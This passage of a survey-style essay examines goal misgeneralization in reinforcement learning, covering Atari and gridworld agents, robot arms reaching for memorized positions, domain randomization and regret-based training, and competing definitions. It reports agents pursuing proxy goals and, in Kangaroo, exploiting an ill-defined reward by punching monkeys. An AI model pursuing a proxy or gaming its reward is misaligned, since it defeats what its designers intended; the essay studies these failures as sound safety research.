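Gamrian and Goldberg say that the agent "fails completely" and that it relies heavily on the images it receives. Its policy still worked when the pictures were translated to look familiar. But they published scores and did not describe how the paddle moved, so it could have stood still or followed the added square as though it were the ball. They also did not describe how the agent behaved in their test on Road Fighter, a driving game, where an agent trained on the first level scored 0 on each of the later ones.

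*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small grid game in which the agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. In the test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower than in training. Two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the test. Leike and colleagues report that the agents "behave erratically", heading straight for the lava in some episodes and walking into one wall until time ran out in others. An agent that headed for the lava may have been following its old route, but it did not get across, so this is also a loss of skill.

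Leike and colleagues divided problems into two kinds, but not by whether the agent had lost skill or had a wrong goal. In a *specification problem*, the reward differs from what the designers want, while in a *robustness problem*, the reward is right and something else lowers the agent's performance. The moved bridge is a robustness problem, and by this definition an agent that runs past a correctly rewarded coin also has a robustness problem.

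They suggested prioritizing specification problems, because an agent would earn more reward by becoming more robust but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. This argument depends on the agent continuing to learn from rewards in the new setting, so it doesn't apply to a policy that runs to the wall after training has ended.

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, studied agents that navigated generated mazes from a first-person view and did as well as people on average. By optimizing the layout of the mazes, they found some, including surprisingly simple ones, where the agents suffered "catastrophic failures". Mazes where one agent failed also made others fail, even those with quite different networks. The abstract describes the agents as "failing to find the goal", which could mean wandering in circles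 or heading purposefully for the wrong place. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, likewise say that agents trained in a few environments can "fail dangerously" in new ones, which describes the consequences of the failure but not its type.

The agents in Amidar, Breakout and the lava world each trained in a single environment. Koch and colleagues later listed three preconditions for a failure of objective, the first being a training environment diverse enough to produce robust skills. These agents lacked that diversity, so it's not surprising that the clearest descriptions from these studies are of agents standing still or walking into walls.

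### Pong without watching the ball

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues in Darmstadt found an unexpected shortcut in Pong, one of the simplest video games, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), they trained agents that make decisions in readable steps. These agents list the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree.

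In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The computer's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and their vertical positions are more than 99 percent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the computer's paddle a more reliable signal.

Delfosse and colleagues tested these agents and ordinary deep-network agents on a version of the game in which the opponent was invisible but still playing. Both kinds dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps for the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a person checking them would have thought the agents were playing properly. Agents trained without access to the opponent's position learned to play both versions, so the game can be played without seeing the opponent.

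In another version, the opponent stopped moving after it returned the ball. This tests for a wrong target better than hiding the opponent does, because an agent that depends on seeing the opponent has nothing to follow once it is hidden. Freezing the opponent keeps the cue visible but separates it from the ball, much as moving the coin separates it from the wall. An agent that had learned to stay level with the opponent could do so perfectly and miss every ball. The decision tree makes this a plausible explanation of the readable agents' behavior. For the ordinary agents, the published scores do not show whether the paddle stayed level with the opponent or just drifted.

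Delfosse and colleagues call the problem "goal misalignment" and cite Koch and colleagues for the idea of a side-goal that matches the target goal only in training. They distinguish this problem from an ill-defined reward, which they find in the game Kangaroo. A mother is supposed to climb to her captive baby, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents stay at the bottom and punch them.

Their answer to all three questions is therefore yes, at least for the readable agents, though they were writing after the concept of goal misgeneralization had become available. Whether "goal" is the right word for the Pong case is debatable, since one could equally say that the agent's goal is to meet the ball but it estimates the ball's position badly. Shah and colleagues require that the agent can still carry out the intended task in the new setting. This would probably exclude the Pong case, because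 these agents could not return the ball without the opponent to guide them.

### Easier games and lower scores

A low score in an altered game may only mean that the game has become harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by making games easier. They produced more than 200 variations of Atari games by editing the games' memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. They removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, and moved the protective shields in Space Invaders sideways by 1 or 3 pixels.

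In one study, about 130 people each practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the altered version had a new maze. The agents' scores mostly fell on the altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep networks, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

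Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents had been choosing "the right actions for the wrong reasons". They argue that a drop in performance on a harder task could come from a poor ability to adapt, but that a drop on an easier one reveals a misaligned policy. The first claim is right, but the second doesn't follow, because an agent can lose its skills in an easy situation that looks unfamiliar. Witty and colleagues' agent, for example, stood still on a board that was closer to completion. In Freeway, a chicken that never leaves the roadside scores no better than one that runs skillfully to the wrong place, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the agent lost its skills or pursued the wrong goal.

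Color changes had little effect on agents that receive a list of objects instead of a picture, so at least some of the ordinary agents' losses came from failing to recognize what was on the screen. Changes to the rules of play still greatly reduced the performance of most of the object-list agents, although the decision-tree agents from the Pong study lost less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games. For most of the variations, then, the scores show that agents depended on details that people could do without, but not what the agents did instead.

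### Robot arms that reach for the old position

Recent tests on simulated robots describe behavior more fully. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and many developers measure them on the LIBERO benchmark. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. They made larger changes and tested OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅, which had all scored above 90 percent on the original benchmark.

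When Zhou and colleagues moved the target object by more than 0.2 simulator units, OpenVLA and π₀ never succeeded, while π₀.₅ sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4. The arm went "toward the original, memorized location rather than the object's actual position". When they removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, it picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

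Of all the failures in this group, these look most like competent pursuit of a wrong target, because the arm completes a reach to a particular place. Zhou and colleagues favor a simpler explanation, that the model is replaying a memorized movement. In CoinRun, agents got past pits and enemies they had never seen on the way to the wall, so it makes sense to say they were trying to reach it. The robot tests moved the object but put nothing new between the arm and the old position, so a replayed movement and a purposeful reach would look the same. Starting the arm from an unfamiliar position might distinguish them.

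Zhou and colleagues described where the arm went but classed the behavior as overfitting, along with the models' failure to combine two tasks they could do separately. The models had learned from demonstrations, so this case is closer to the brake light example than to the coin example. Success rates alone would not have revealed this behavior. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures how each model's performance changes from its own undisturbed level. This is useful for comparing models, but it would not reveal such behavior either unless someone also watched the arm.

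*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such shortcuts to the way researchers assemble robot data. Large collections consist of many smaller sets, each with little variety and little in common with the others. If one set contains only red objects and one task, and another contains only blue objects and a different task, a policy can tell which task to perform from the color, without reading the instruction. Adding a third set with only green objects would increase the variety of colors, but color would still identify the task. Breaking this link requires examples of the same task with objects of different colors.

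## Domain randomization and transfer from simulation to robots

Robotics researchers have long used *domain randomization* as a remedy for policies that depend on the wrong features. They vary features of the simulator during training so that a policy cannot depend on any feature having a particular value. They use it mainly for *sim-to-real transfer*, which means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. Training on the robot itself is slow and tends to break it. But no simulator matches the real world exactly, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap, so a policy may come to depend on something that is true only in the simulator.

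### The method step by step

A researcher first builds a simulator that roughly matches the robot and its surroundings. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes this calibration as the usual first step, because the randomized versions have to cover the conditions that the robot will meet. The researcher then chooses which parameters to vary, such as the friction of a table or the color of a block, and a range for each. At the start of every episode the program draws new values, and most of them stay fixed until the episode ends. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over all the draws:

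best policy = the π that maximizes E[R(π, μ)], with μ drawn from ρ

Here μ is the list of parameter values (the context, in the notation of contextual Markov decision processes), ρ is the distribution they come from, and R(π, μ) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with those values. The researcher then runs the policy on the robot without further training.

Some researchers use the term "domain randomization" more narrowly than others. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) considers only changes to how the simulator produces an observation, such as changes to lighting. Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the term more broadly, to any training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. By that definition, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had trained with domain randomization.

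### Jakobi's unreliable simulations

The reasoning behind domain randomization is older than deep reinforcement learning. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, set it out for robot controllers produced by artificial evolution. A genetic algorithm tested a population of small neural networks in simulated trials, bred new ones from the high scorers, and repeated this for thousands of generations.

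Jakobi divided a simulation into two parts. The "base set" contains the interactions between robot and environment that the behavior needs, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The "implementation aspects" are all the other details, which the programmer has to fill in but which have no basis in reality. He proposed varying the base set slightly from trial to trial, so that controllers could tolerate errors in the model, and varying the implementation aspects so much that no controller could score reliably while depending on them.

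The simulation has to vary between trials. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tried adding more noise to a simulation than the real robot experienced. The noise was present in every trial, so controllers evolved to use it, and they failed badly on the real robot.

Jakobi used the rule to evolve controllers for a T-junction task in a simulation that contained no T-junction. A Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, had to drive down a corridor, detect which side a light shone from, and turn to that side at the junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of one straight corridor, the program moved it into the middle of another, facing the wall. The simulation had a wall behind the robot where a real junction would have had an opening, so Jakobi randomized the sensor readings from that stretch of wall, and controllers evolved to ignore them. The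 real robot turned the correct way in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor narrower than any in the simulation.

The second experiment is closer to the later work on goal misgeneralization. A robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square beside it, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. Controllers that had evolved on the real robot in steadier light failed completely under these lamps. Jakobi's controller, evolved in simulation, reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials.

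The triangle was on the left in half of the simulated trials and on the right in the other half. Jakobi listed its position among the things a controller must not depend on. If the triangle had always been on the right, a controller that went to the right-hand shape would have scored perfectly without telling a triangle from a square. By varying the position, Jakobi removed a proxy much like the right-hand end of a CoinRun level before any controller could learn it.

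### Textures, friction and a robot hand

Two decades later, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to deep networks in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using supervised learning with the correct position supplied for every training image. They varied the camera's position, the lights, the textures of every surface, the positions of the objects and the number of other objects on the table. Many of the textures looked nothing like real materials. They reasoned that, with enough variety, the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation".

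The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs and 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's parts, the puck's friction and the delay between actions. A policy with memory succeeded in 89 percent of 28 trials on the real arm, and in 91 percent after the team taped a packet of chips under the puck.

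A policy trained without randomization failed all 10 trials, while one trained with randomization succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials. Neither policy had memory, so this comparison is fairer than one with the policy that did. Memory helps because it lets a policy infer from the puck's first movements how heavy or slippery the puck is. The choice of which parameters to randomize mattered too. The policy with memory succeeded only 29 percent of the time when trained with a fixed delay between actions, and only 25 percent when trained without simulated sensor noise.

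Neither Tobin and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues cite Jakobi, but *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2022) cites both Jakobi's 1995 paper and Sadeghi and Levine's 2016 work on flying robots as examples of using varied conditions to cross the reality gap.

OpenAI combined both kinds of variation to control a five-fingered robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained the hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 rotations. They randomized the block's size by up to 5 percent and masses by up to 50 percent, along with friction, gravity, sensor noise, delays and the appearance of the scene. In simulation, the median was 50 rotations per trial. On the real hand, it was 13 with all the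 randomizations, 2 without the randomized physics, and 0 with no randomization. Each of these figures comes from ten trials of one policy, and the best policy's trials ranged from 1 rotation to 50.

This robustness required much more training. Learning to turn the block took about 100 years of simulated experience in the randomized simulator, compared with about 3 years in a fixed one.

Choosing the ranges by hand was also laborious, so Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) developed automatic domain randomization in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Bhoopchand and colleagues later used it for the agent that followed its partner. Each parameter starts at a single value. The program repeatedly picks a parameter, sets it to one end of its current range and measures how well the policy does there. If average performance is above an upper threshold, the range widens at that end,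 and if it is below a lower threshold, the range narrows. The team trained the policy on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the real hand solved a Rubik's cube. The policy only carried out the moves, which an ordinary program had worked out.

### How the robots failed

These researchers mostly reported losses of skill. The robot hand dropped the block, usually while turning its wrist downwards, or got stuck when an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not include. Hands controlled by memoryless policies often got stuck and ran out of time. In three of Jakobi's five failures with the triangle, the robot spun on the spot for too long. Another happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and blocking the light. In the fifth, the robot drove into a wall for no obvious reason. Jakobi does not report that the robot ever went to the square.

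Tobin and colleagues report the result closest to a network learning the wrong target. When they left other objects out of the training images, the average error on photographs of a single object barely changed, from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. On photographs with other objects present, it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. The network may have learned to locate whatever was on the table, which would have been correct in every training image, and then accurately located the wrong object. Or it may have given a position between the objects. The average error does not distinguish these two possibilities. Tobin and colleagues concluded only that the training images need to include other objects.

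None of these experiments produced a clear case of a robot competently doing the wrong task. But their design made such a case unlikely, because the researchers varied the goal as well as the surroundings.

| Experiment | Goal | What varied about the goal in training |
|---|---|---|
| Jakobi | Drive to the triangle | Whether it was on the left or right |
| Tobin and colleagues | Locate a particular object | Its position and texture |
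| Peng and colleagues | Push the puck to a target | The target's position, in every episode |
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Turn the block to an orientation | The orientation, after every success |
| Akkaya and colleagues | Turn the cube or one of its faces | Which turn to make |

They had practical reasons for this, since a robot arm that can push a puck to only one place isn't much use. In the last three experiments, the policy also received the current goal as an input and could not earn much reward without using it. The lack of wrong-target failures is therefore weak evidence about what randomizing friction or textures would do if the goal stayed in one place.

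The simulated arms in Zhou and colleagues' 2025 tests kept reaching for an object's old position. They had trained without such variety in the goal.

Tobin and colleagues randomized object color and camera position in 2017, but both still caused problems for robot models in Liu and colleagues' 2025 tests. Researchers can now produce variety in other ways besides adjusting a physics simulator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to generative models that create interactive environments and to world models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to an action.

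### What randomizing friction leaves alone

Suppose Peng and colleagues had randomized the same 95 parameters but kept the target in the center of the table. The policy would have met heavy pucks, slippery pucks and slow motors, but the best action would always have been to push the puck to the center, so it could have ignored the target. Randomizing the friction would have made the policy better at pushing the puck to the center, even when the target was elsewhere. On the real table, with targets placed at random in a square 30 cm wide and a tolerance of 7 cm, pushing every puck to the center would succeed about 17 percent of the time.

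*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formula that helps explain this. It treats an observation as a function o(x, e), where x is the relevant properties of the scene, such as an object's position, and e is the irrelevant ones, such as its texture. Training minimizes the average error over random draws of both. If the right answer doesn't depend on e, this encourages the network to ignore e. But this training doesn't separate two parts of x that always change together, such as the positions of the coin and the end wall in CoinRun. Agents trained on Procgen's levels, which already vary in appearance, still ran past the coin.

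Randomizing textures helps when the proxy is a color or texture. Tobin and colleagues gave every object a random texture, so their network could identify its target only by shape and size. If Langosco and colleagues had given their yellow line a new color in each training maze, going to yellow things would no longer have earned reward, and training would have favored learning the line's shape.

Putting the coin in random places is therefore domain randomization applied to another variable. One objection to treating goal misgeneralization as a separate problem is that it may just be what happens when someone forgets to randomize something. Jakobi's rule would have covered the coin, and moving it in as few as 2 percent of training levels made a large difference.

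The objection is right about the cause in CoinRun, but the remedy is harder than it implies, because someone has to realize that the coin's position is a variable. Jakobi thought the hardest part of making aspects of a simulation unreliable was identifying them, because most arise by accident and can be "subtle and hard to spot". Automatic domain randomization does not solve this problem. It sets how widely each parameter varies, but people still choose the parameters, and the coin's position will never change if they leave it out.

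Jakobi did not have to predict whether a controller would prefer the triangle or the right-hand side. It was enough to vary the two separately, because selection by fitness score then favored controllers that used the intended feature. A cautious designer could try to vary every feature independently, without having any particular proxy in mind. But any environment has a great many features, and each new source of variation makes learning harder. Jakobi warned that with too much variation, no reliable controller would evolve.

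The objection also groups together very different outcomes. The block that caught in a screw hole was also a case of missing randomization, since the simulator had no screw holes. But the hand got stuck, whereas the CoinRun agent ran skillfully to the wrong place. Both failures can have the same kind of cause and remedy, so knowing the cause is not enough to predict what the robot will do.

### Average return and worst-case regret

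Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a training method that finds the missing variation for itself. In their formal setting there is a set of levels, a true goal R and a proxy goal R̃, both written as reward functions. V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal. The policy's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible policy for that level:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

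A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the optimum on the true goal. For an agent that might learn to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most other mazes are distinguishing. A fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

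Ordinary training, including domain randomization, aims to maximize average return but in practice stops near the maximum. The analysis therefore covers any policy whose average return is within a small ε of the best. For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the first theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this standard in training but pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, where its return falls more than βC short of the best possible.

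The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy and, in distinguishing levels, does so in the way that is worst for the true goal. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing training levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones. Since distinguishing levels make up only a fraction α of the training levels, its average is at most α below the best. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes, a policy that always goes to the corner is at most 0.01 below the best average. If every maze in deployment is distinguishing with C = 0.5, the same policy can be more than 0.5 below the best.

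The alternative is *minimax expected regret*. An imagined adversary looks at the policy and chooses the mix of levels where its expected regret is highest, and training seeks the policy that keeps this worst case as low as possible:

minimize over π: the maximum, over all mixes of levels, of expected regret

The second theorem is that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mix of the available levels occurs there. In this setting the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle be optimal in all of them. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels. When a policy cannot observe everything about its level, the guarantee weakens by the smallest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve.

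The two theorems show only that average-return training can produce the wrong goal, not that it will. They don't account for inductive bias, which might favor the true goal or the proxy. A policy with low regret on every mix of levels is by definition close to optimal everywhere, so the guarantee for minimax regret is not very surprising, but finding such a policy is difficult.

Using regret instead of return matters in practice. An adversary that looked for levels with low returns might choose mazes where the cheese is out of reach and the agent can learn nothing. These mazes have zero regret, because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against the lowest return can still produce goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little return to any policy.

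### Three small mazes

Real training algorithms can only approximate the adversary. Unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, adjusts the training levels as the agent learns, favoring those where the agent's estimated regret is high. Researchers developed it to speed up learning and make agents' skills more robust, so this remedy for goal misgeneralization also comes from earlier work on generalization.

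Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with domain randomization in three maze games on a 15 × 15 grid. In the first, the proxy was the top left corner, where the cheese usually was. In the second, the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. Levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, but distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Distinguishing levels made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training levels, with further runs at zero and 100 percent. They tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

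Domain randomization drew its levels from this fixed mixture. In the corner and key games, it produced goal misgeneralization until about 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough to prevent it. Below these thresholds, the agents competently pursued the proxy when the two goals required different behavior. Randomizing a variable therefore prevents misgeneralization only if the informative values come up often enough, and how often depends on the game.

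The first of the two regret-based methods, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret. It sometimes draws new levels from the ordinary generator and estimates the agent's regret on them, and at other times trains the agent on stored levels. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and estimates the agent's regret on the edited levels. If an agent ignores cheese outside the corner, mazes with such cheese have high regret, so both methods should show them to the agent more often.

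This mostly worked. In the corner game, every regret-based method prevented goal misgeneralization when 1 percent of the generator's levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. One version of ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every proportion above zero, even 1 in 100,000. But that version had the advantage of a separate program that solved each maze and supplied the exact best return, and such a program would not normally be available for a robot handling objects.

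Without it, the researchers estimated the best return in a level from the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. This estimate can be too low when the agent has never done well in a level. In the key game, distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. The level then appears to have little regret, and the method passes it over. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in the key game than plain domain randomization. Its wider search probably made matters worse by giving it more opportunities to follow misleading estimates.

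The regret-based methods also depend on what the generator can produce. They need distinguishing levels to be available, with a reward that is still correct in them, though nobody has to name the proxy or identify those levels beforehand, which partly answers the difficulty with domain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in such rare situations. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, the edits made by the standard version of ACCEL could not create any. Another version prevented goal misgeneralization even then, but only because the researchers had written an editing rule that allowed the cheese to leave the corner.

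## Whether a drop in reward can be divided into lost skill and wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write both the true goal and the proxy as reward functions, so anyone can compute how well a policy does on each. But a researcher watching a trained agent fail can usually observe only its behavior. To call the failure goal misgeneralization, the researcher has to infer that the agent still has its skills and is using them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues each proposed a rule for making this inference, and applying the two rules to the same older study can lead to different conclusions.

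### Goal-seekers and fixed policies

Langosco and colleagues took their rule from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by their mechanism and others as rational agents with beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because one would then have to explain why it chose a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only maps positions to moves, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

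Orseau and colleagues turned this choice into a calculation. A *device* is a fixed rule leading from inputs to outputs, and an *agent*, in their narrower sense, acts more or less optimally for some reward function. Given a trajectory τ, the record of what a system saw and did, Langosco and colleagues compute two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = sum over reward functions R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_dev(τ) = sum over devices d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

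The first is the probability of seeing that trajectory from a system pursuing some unknown reward, and the second from a system following some unknown fixed rule. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

probability of being an agent = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

By this definition, a policy's goal has misgeneralized if its test reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its test trajectories. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate reward, so a researcher can also use it to estimate which goal the agent is pursuing.

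Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20 × 20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal. They assumed that an agent takes a shortest route to its goal, apart from random errors. A device could respond only to the type of square ahead in the direction of its last move. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
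|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, walks straight to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, walks to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, wanders unless it meets its old path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, walks to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation assigns the same probability to a walker that goes to the wrong square as to one that goes to the right square. It therefore only identifies whether the walker is competently pursuing some goal, and the low reward is needed to show that the goal is wrong.

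The result for the wanderer is less decisive than it looks. A random walk of 50 steps, with four possible moves at each step, has a −log probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so the devices explain the wandering no better than chance. The wanderer counts as a device only because the goal-seeking explanation is slightly worse than chance.

Langosco and colleagues scripted these trajectories, without a neural network, to imitate a misgeneralizing policy and an incapable one. The table shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, but the failures of trained agents may be less clear. A policy that headed for the old square and got stuck half the time would have been a harder test.

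They did not run the calculation on CoinRun or their other Procgen games. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose, and that the computation "quickly becomes intractable for large and complex environments". In CoinRun they counted outcomes instead. According to the 2022 paper, they counted the agents that died or got stuck on the training levels, and the agents that reached the end without the coin on levels where the coin had been moved. Because the two counts come from different levels, they do not divide up a single drop in reward.

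Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a more practical check. They measured return under both the true goal and the proxy on the same kind of test levels. A low true return with a high proxy return points to a wrong goal, while low returns on both suggest lost skill. This method requires no prior over goals, but someone has to name the proxy first, and an agent pursuing a third goal would look as if it had lost skill.

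Even with unlimited computing power, the formula might not settle the CoinRun case. The experiment with the permeable wall suggested that the policy favors moving right. A device that follows the rule "move right, and jump when something is in the way" is almost as simple as the goal "get as far right as possible", so this agent may be similar to the thermostat. If timing the jumps over moving enemies takes a long list of rules, the agent is more like AlphaGo.

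The answer also depends on which devices the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues point out that a sufficiently general device can contain a planner and its goal. If computing time doesn't matter, describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by at most a fixed amount. They accept that the question is relative to the observer and call the result a subjective probability.

### What a model could do after a little tuning

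Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover any learning system. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, would get it to do the task well there. "Quick" means relative to learning the task from scratch. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if an observer can view the model as already doing that task well, without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the test setting:

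1. The model has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

They illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which explain her past bookings equally well. It then books her an expensive night flight. Changing the weights would correct this, so the assistant is capable of the intended task. It lacks the capability to choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no weight for that.

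The first condition is the one that Langosco and colleagues lack.

Shah and colleagues describe their test of capability as provisional and don't say how quick the tuning has to be. The test is also hard to apply to older research, because a reader can't tune an agent from a 2018 paper if only its scores are available. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues looked for skills that the model visibly kept.

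Their definition greatly increases the number of precedents. Besides the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves, they list one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, and another that predicted pneumonia partly from which hospital had taken the X-ray. They give "detect rulers" and "detect hospital" as the misgeneralized goals, and "image feature detection" as the capability, which any working image classifier has. These cases date from 2016 to 2018. If they count as goal misgeneralization, machine learning researchers had been documenting it for years under the name of spurious correlation.

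The narrower definition probably excludes image classifiers. A classifier makes one decision per image, so it has no route to a target and no obstacles to get past. "Say malignant when there is a ruler" describes both the device and the goal, so there is almost no difference for p_agt and p_dev to capture. Langosco and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward.

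Another example in Shah and colleagues' paper is hard to classify as lost skill or wrong goal. They gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues say its goal was to ask at least one question before answering, but one could equally say it was copying the format of the samples.

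### When the designer's intention decides

Both definitions are hard to apply to the agent that learned the word "dax" from black pencils and then chose a black fork over a blue pencil. Its behavior would probably qualify as goal-seeking, since it crossed a room to reach the fork. But Langosco and colleagues also require a low test reward, and here the reward depended on a scoring convention. If Hill and colleagues had awarded the points for color instead of shape, the same behavior would have earned full reward. The second condition of Shah and colleagues' definition cannot be checked either, because nobody had decided whether "dax" meant the color or the shape.

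The yellow-gem maze has the same problem, and the two definitions would give different results for some of its trials even if the designers had wanted the agent to collect lines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the red line was often invisible at the agent's low resolution. A little tuning could hardly teach an agent to head for something it can't see, so trials where the line was invisible would be capability failures under Shah and colleagues' first condition. They would still be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent walked competently to the gem.

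CoinRun with a moved coin avoids the difficulty because the game's reward rule existed before anyone thought of moving the coin. A precedent is therefore much more convincing if the reward rule is the same in training and in the test.

### What training leaves open and what it partly settles

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an exact condition under which training leaves the goal undetermined. A training environment is *ambiguous* between the reward U and another reward Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that if pursuing Ũ gives very poor results on U in some other setting, a training method that may return any optimal agent may return one that pursues Ũ in that setting. This follows almost directly from the definition, since such an agent is also optimal for U in training.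 The result requires the agent to be fully optimal for Ũ in the new setting, so real CoinRun agents, which sometimes die, could meet this requirement only approximately.

CoinRun's original levels are ambiguous in this sense between getting the coin and reaching the end, and the yellow-line maze between color and shape. In Keys and Chests, the modified version of Heist, keys alone earned nothing, so the training reward distinguished opening chests from collecting keys and partly settled the goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have overvalued keys because it came across them more often than rewards.

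Monster Gridworld is another partly settled case. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, lists five goals that the agent might have learned. Training rules out collecting only apples, because the monsters catch the agent, and collecting only shields, because shields earn nothing. But three others would do about equally well in short episodes:

- collect both apples and shields all the time
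- collect shields while there are monsters, and apples afterwards
- collect exactly five shields, one for each monster, and then apples

The second is the intended goal, but the agent behaved more as if it had learned the first. The post's explanation is that training tends to find the simplest goal that works, because more settings of the network's parameters produce it. This is a conjecture that the post does not test.

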